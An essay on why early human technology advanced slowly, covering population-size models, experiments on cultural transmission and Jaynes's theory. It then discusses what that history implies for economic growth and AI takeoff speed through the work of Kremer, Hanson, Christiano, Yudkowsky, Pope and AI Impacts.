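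The loss of fishing is uncertain too. Some historical records suggest that Tasmanians did eat fish when Europeans arrived, and the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich disputed the seal explanation on the grounds that seal bones continue in the record after the fish bones stop.

Whatever happened to the bone points, some 4,000 isolated people knew how to weave baskets from plant fiber. The much larger population of the Paleolithic world was therefore probably not too small to keep a skill like making cord.

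### Larger tests

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) tested the idea by comparing the fishing gear of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Islands make a better test than continents because researchers can more easily tell who was in contact with whom. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people and about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. Across the ten societies, larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and tools with more parts. Both results held after Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each society.

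Ten societies is a small sample, but *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same relationship among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

The results for foragers are different. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reviewed eight studies that tested population against at least one other explanation. The two studies of food producers found that population had an effect, but the six of hunter-gatherers, which included samples of 20, 49 and 85 recent groups, found none. In most of those six, the best predictor was environmental risk, with foragers having more elaborate tools where food was more likely to fail.

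This supports the view that people invent things when they need them. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) connects this view with the climate, which became much less stable from about 800,000 years ago and probably made food supplies less reliable.

The six-to-two count exaggerates the case against population, though, because the six studies are not independent. One reanalyzed the same 20 groups as another, and Mark Collard worked on several of the six. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues also argue in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the relevant number is how many people share information. A census of one forager group doesn't measure this if its members regularly learn from neighboring groups.

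Collard and his coauthors had already answered a similar objection, that the censuses are inaccurate. Foragers tend to have simpler tools in productive environments, where their populations are usually denser, so better population figures would probably still not support the theory. This is a good answer, but it leaves open how many people shared information. People in harsh places may have kept up wider contacts because they sometimes needed help. Until someone measures those contacts, the forager studies are evidence against a simple effect of population size, but they don't refute Henrich's model.

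### Do people copy the best?

The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues point out that the model depends on learners copying the most skilled person. In simulations, population size has no effect if children copy only their parents or if everyone copies the most common behavior. Many studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents.

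Henrich and colleagues reply that people learn first from their parents and later copy someone better, if they find such a person. Young Aka men in central Africa, for instance, learn from great elephant hunters. Henrich had already accounted for learning from parents in his 2004 paper. If people copy the expert only a fraction *p* of the time, the whole equation is multiplied by *p*, so skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same.

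That result depends on an assumption that is easy to miss: children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If they lost as much as people who copy an expert, the equation would become

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + *p* ln *N*)

With *α* at 8, *β* at 1 and *p* at one half, the critical population would then rise from 1,670 to about 2.8 million. The truth is probably in between, since parents have years to correct a child's mistakes. The model gives good reason to expect that population has some effect, but its thresholds are too sensitive to use as estimates for real societies.

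Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can set the size of each group. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and his coworkers put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game over 15 rounds. They could see how well other members of their group had done and choose whom to copy. Larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. Small groups were more likely to give up the net, which was harder but earned more, and settle for the arrowhead.

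Andersson and Read reanalyzed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and found that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the answer depends on whether one analyzes individuals or groups. A group of 16 has eight times as many chances as a pair to produce one good net, even if its members are no better on average. Whether a skill survives depends mostly on the group's best result, provided that others copy it.

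People don't always benefit from having more examples to copy. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier planes. The planes improved over the generations only when people had seen a single example. Those who saw more had access to better planes, but they may have had too much to remember. A Paleolithic learner would have had years to study an expert, so we can't learn much from either experiment about the size of the effect in real life.

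Contact between groups may matter more than the size of any one of them. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) models separate populations that occasionally exchange migrants. The migrants bring inventions that people can combine with local ones to make something new. In this model, unlike Henrich's, a small change in population can have a disproportionately large effect on the number of inventions. This could help explain the wheel, which combined skills in carpentry, metalworking and transport, but not cord, which needs no such combination.

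### Social penalties

Even a good idea may fail if other people dislike it. In his 2022 essay "The Gossip Trap", the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that early humans lived in groups small enough for gossip to control everyone. People spent their effort managing their reputations, and the group pulled down anyone who stood out. On this view, civilization began when societies grew too large for gossip to control.

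Some evidence supports the first part. The anthropologist Richard Lee described how Ju/'hoansi foragers in the Kalahari insulted a successful hunter's meat to keep him from becoming arrogant. But discouraging arrogance is different from rejecting a better tool. The Ju/'hoansi still ate the meat, and a hunter with a better arrow would have given everyone more of it.

Foragers also adopt new technology when it suits them. Henrich and colleagues mention that the Aka took up the crossbow, and that a Khanty man in Siberia built a stronger sledge for use with snowmobiles, borrowing features from Russian horse-drawn sledges. Other Khanty communities then copied his design. These cases are recent, but they show that life in a small society doesn't prevent people from innovating or copying others' innovations.

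The clearest cases of resistance come from later societies. Crawford describes laborers who smashed and burned machines that threatened their jobs. He also notes that skilled medieval craftsmen could earn more money and prestige by making clockwork novelties for aristocrats than practical machines. Neither explanation applies well to foragers, who had no wages or aristocratic patrons. Hoel's idea might explain why large institutions came late, but nobody has shown that gossip delayed a particular tool.

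### Were early minds different?

Grace's list includes the possibility that early people lacked some basic concept, such as abstraction or "changing the world around you to make it better". People who followed long sequences of steps to turn a stone into a tool are unlikely to have lacked the second. Writing and collected data help us think, so their absence could have delayed astronomy or engineering. Their absence is a much weaker explanation for why rope took so long, and a lack of writing can't explain the delay in inventing writing itself.

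*The Acheulean handaxe* (2016) considers whether a biological improvement in the brain about 100,000 years ago could explain why culture changed faster in the later Stone Age. The patchy African record that Scerri and Will reviewed counts against this, since signs of modern behavior disappear between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and return later. Changes in population, contact or climate fit this pattern better because they can reverse. However, Collard and colleagues cite genetic estimates that the African population was shrinking when the signs first appeared.

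One suggestion on Grace's list comes from the psychologist Julian Jaynes. In her summary, early people "lacked self awareness" and could only repeat what they usually repeated. Several MetaFilter members objected in *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now* that this misreports him. As they understood Jaynes, people in the early agricultural states had original thoughts but experienced them as the voices of gods. One member added that hunter-gatherers don't seem to think this way.

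The objection is partly right. In his 1976 book *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind*, Jaynes claimed that ancient people lacked our introspective self-awareness, but he didn't think this stopped them from solving new problems. His evidence came largely from ancient texts such as the *Iliad*, in which gods tell the heroes what to do. Such texts aren't evidence about minds 50,000 years ago, and a poet may have had other reasons for making gods speak.

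Jaynes's own dates also rule out his theory as an answer to Grace. He placed the beginning of modern self-awareness around the end of the second millennium BCE. By then people had been using wheels and writing for some two thousand years.

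## What does slow early progress imply about growth, intelligence and AI takeoff?

If people 50,000 years ago had minds like ours, such minds can go a very long time without producing much. That seems relevant to AI, especially to takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humans.

Few people have drawn this lesson from Grace's two posts. The follow-up doesn't mention AI, and writers on takeoff rarely cite either post. They are more likely to cite her other research. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, for instance, cites it for examples of technologies that improved gradually. But several economists and AI researchers have argued from the same history, and so has Grace in later writing.

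Paul Christiano, who works on making AI safe, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI will transform the world. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which would give some warning. Yudkowsky thinks growth could look ordinary right up until an AI overwhelms everyone.

### Growth that starts slowly

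In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. It has three parts:

- Output is *Y* = *Ap*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and *α* is less than one. Land is fixed, so doubling the number of people less than doubles the food.
- Population grows until output per person falls to subsistence, *ȳ*. This gives *p* = (*A*/*ȳ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)), so population can rise only when technology does.
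- Everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use it. Technology therefore grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* measures how inventive each person is.

Putting these together gives

growth rate of population = *gp*/(1 − *α*)

Here the growth rate rises with the population, rather than staying the same as in ordinary exponential growth, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

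When Kremer fitted this relation to population estimates, the annual growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for every billion people. At that rate, a population of 4 million would take about 33,000 years to double, while a billion would take about 130. The people Grace describes went without rope for 22,000 years, which is less than one doubling, so a growth economist would expect very little to happen in that time.

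Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Africa and Eurasia, and from each other. By 1500, the larger the landmass, the more advanced its technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The model predicts this pattern, but there are only five cases, and they also differed in their crops and animals.

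The main objection is that nobody knows the early growth rates. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found very little evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-time change fits the evidence at least as well as a continuing trend does.

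The trend has also stopped. If we start from the 3 billion people alive in 1960, Kremer's fitted rate gives an infinite population in about 2024, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s because people had fewer children as they became richer. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of the model, but it means new ideas no longer increase the population as they did.

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson describes world output as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. He estimated doubling times of about 224,000 years for foraging, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. He thinks industry is heading toward that last figure, but in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* he says the economy doubled about every fifteen years over the past century. In Hanson's model, Grace's 50,000 years cover less than a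 quarter of one forager doubling time.

The economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new growth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. The economy grew a few hundredfold under each earlier mode before the next took over, which suggested to Hanson that another might arrive within a century.

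Hanson called this only a weak suggestion, and his estimates varied widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time at one month to four years. Such a wide range is not surprising, because the forecast rests on two earlier jumps.

Christiano made a more basic objection in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He argued that three separate modes fit very badly after 1500, the period with the best data, even though they take more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve and so should fit much better. He prefers a model by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, in which the economy tends to double faster as it gets larger, but with a lot of random variation.

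In both accounts, fast growth can follow a slow start. In Kremer's model, the same equation produces both the slowest growth and the fastest. In Hanson's, a forager who studied the previous 100,000 years would have had no reason to expect farming.

AI could restore Kremer's loop. According to another report from Open Philanthropy, standard growth models usually predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers well enough. More machines produce more output, which pays for more machines, and this loop isn't slowed by people choosing to have smaller families. But growth has been roughly constant since 1900, according to the same report, so explosive growth depends on AI being a much better substitute for people than earlier machines were.

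### Cleverness or accumulated knowledge?

People can also read the history as evidence about intelligence, but their conclusions depend on the timescale. People with good brains achieved almost nothing for many lifetimes, which makes brains look less important than accumulated knowledge. But on an evolutionary timescale, one ape species changed a little and overtook every other species almost at once, which makes brains look more important.

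Grace explored the first idea in her 2020 post "Cultural accumulation", which doesn't discuss AI. She asked what a modern person could achieve if sent back to the year 1200. She thought they probably couldn't achieve much, because most people can't even draw a working bicycle. An expert could perhaps build one from wood, iron and leather, but without machine-made parts it might not be worth riding.

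Grace then imagined sending all of modern society back in time. People might know how to use today's tools to make more of them, but have forgotten how to make them starting from medieval tools. On this view, much of what we inherit is in objects rather than people's heads, and each generation forgets the methods it no longer needs.

One reader was confident he could work out a bicycle with a day or two to think, and another bet him $500 that he couldn't. They called off the bet because the first reader's videos didn't settle whether he had succeeded. Martín López, a shipbuilder with Cortés, is a better counterexample from the same discussion, because he directed the people of Tlaxcala in building a fleet for the attack on Tenochtitlan. But López had fittings salvaged from Spanish ships, so his case tends to support Grace.

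AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* connects this idea to takeoff. It argues that humans may have succeeded because innovations such as language improved their group intelligence, and that individual humans may not be vastly smarter than other apes. If so, an AI slightly smarter than a person wouldn't gain much from its extra intelligence alone. brandonwie.dev's *The Next Intelligence Explosion Is Social, Not Computational* (2026) reports a similar argument by three Google researchers, who think that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization and that leaps in AI will too.

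Yudkowsky has argued for the opposite conclusion. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and the two lineages' brains are still similar in design, yet only ours reached the Moon. If a fairly small change to a brain can make that much difference, a small change to an AI might too. But *New report*, the announcement of his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", lists as an open problem how much of the gap between us and chimpanzees comes from smarter individuals and how much from a one-time gain in the ability to accumulate knowledge.

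Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which depended only slightly on making tools or teaching others. Simple changes might have made them far better at both, but selection for those changes was weak. AI developers do care about usefulness and keep looking for improvements, so they should find such changes early, while each one still makes only a modest difference.

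This implies that someone who had bred apes for technology from the start would have seen gradual progress, with creatures a little worse than us along the way. The AI researcher Richard Ngo was not convinced. In 2020 he gave only a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that developers will keep pursuing every simple, powerful change.

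One of his reasons is that small gains in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer. If each generation copies a skill correctly with probability *q*, the skill lasts 1/(1 − *q*) generations on average. Raising *q* from 90 to 95 percent doubles this from 10 generations to 20, and at 99 percent it is 100. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

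Ngo's doubt about developers is harder to assess. Developers could overlook an important idea for years while computers improved, then find it and make a large jump. But they search deliberately and can copy each other's successes, so they probably miss fewer simple changes than evolution did.

### Pope and Kulveit on culture

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope offered a different explanation for the human leap. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, changing slightly in each generation.

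Pope supposed that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of this learning, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On this view, humans took off because culture let them keep some of what each generation learned, when almost all of it had previously been lost.

AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate, because developers put most of the computing power directly into training a large model. They don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the design. So Pope concluded that human evolution gives us no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI. He still thought a fast takeoff was possible for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

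The figure of 100,000 is very rough, since it treats one update to a brain as worth about as much as one generation of genetic change. A bigger problem, raised by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, is that other animals also pass on what they learn. Teaching and imitation evolved many times, but only humans took off. Something else must have pushed us over a threshold, and Pope's argument doesn't explain what it was.

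Pope answered that culture in other animals has reached its limit and gives each generation a fixed advantage, whereas human culture keeps growing. Kulveit doubted that these animals had reached the limit of what they could transmit. He suggested that symbolic language might be more like a software upgrade, which lets the same brains make much better use of the channels they already have. A similar upgrade could happen in AI.

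Kulveit is right that Pope's argument explains the speed of the human takeoff better than its cause. But the archaeological record gives a reason for caution about the speed too. Toolmakers were clearly building on earlier knowledge by about 600,000 years ago, yet writing didn't appear until almost 600,000 years later. Crossing the threshold was decisive on an evolutionary timescale, but nobody alive at the time would have noticed anything unusual.

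### What carries over to AI?

Several causes of the early slowness don't apply to AI. A Paleolithic child could learn from only a few hundred people, while an AI model trains on much of what people have written. In Henrich's model, skills decay in small groups because learners usually fall short of the expert, but developers can copy a trained AI exactly. The copies don't automatically share what they learn while working, but they can exchange notes, and developers can train the next model on the results.

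Copying by itself may not cause a jump. AI Impacts points out that all software is easy to copy, and that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one already on millions of computers. Copying spreads a large improvement faster, but someone has to make the improvement first.

AI still provides a great deal of labor. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cognitive labor of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year and argues that this will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

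Inventions need materials, machines and experiments as well as intelligence. In Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, Crawford describes how the lack of these delayed progress in steam power. Refined liquid fuel arrived more than 150 years after Thomas Newcomen's first engine. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, so tractors became common only after the internal combustion engine was invented. Smarter engineers might have shortened these delays, but they would still have needed oil wells and better metalwork.

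Suppose inventors spend four-fifths of their time thinking and one-fifth running experiments. If AI makes the thinking a thousand times faster but can't speed up the experiments, invention becomes only about five times as fast. Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed, so the speedup could be somewhat larger.

The effect will differ between fields. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes the related point that even if AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, we couldn't infer from that whether people had reached the stars or learned to upload their brains. One reader of "Cultural accumulation" thought that Grace's account applied best to technology, less well to science, and least to mathematics, where the knowledge is mostly in heads and books. We should therefore expect AI to face the fewest physical delays in mathematics.

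### How often does technology jump?

Past progress gives a rough check on how abrupt a takeoff might be, and much of it was slow. On AXRP in 2021, Grace and the host discussed how long machines had taken to go from beginner level to the best human level. It took about 30 years in both chess and Go, and 21 in the video game StarCraft. Image recognition may have taken only three, though Grace thought the human scores there were unreliable. She suggested that people can share the same basic design and still differ widely in ability, much as wheelbarrows of one design differ in how broken they are. The programs discussed were each built for a single task and date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about systems that can do many kinds of work.

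AI Impacts measures a jump in technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents. Grace said her group had found ten clear cases, across all technologies, of jumps of more than a century's progress. The group found them by asking people for examples, so the count doesn't show how common such jumps are. Some famous inventions were less abrupt than their reputations suggest. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only a moderate jump, and American cotton production was already rising steeply just before it.

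Some measures can also make steady progress look sudden. An open mathematical problem, for example, counts as solved only when the solution is complete, so a model that is nearly good enough scores zero. If many famous problems need roughly the same level of ability, a steadily improving system will solve few of them for years and then many in a short time. Mathematicians working on those problems would experience an abrupt change even if the system's ability had grown steadily.

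The fastest AI takeoffs people imagine depend on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. AI Impacts finds the argument for such a takeoff unconvincing as it stands, because feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of this loop suggested very fast growth.

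The loop's speed depends partly on how researchers check their work. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so an AI can discard a bad one using little compute. Testing a training method requires training a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. AI research may therefore speed up less than mathematics until experiments need less compute or models get better at predicting their results.
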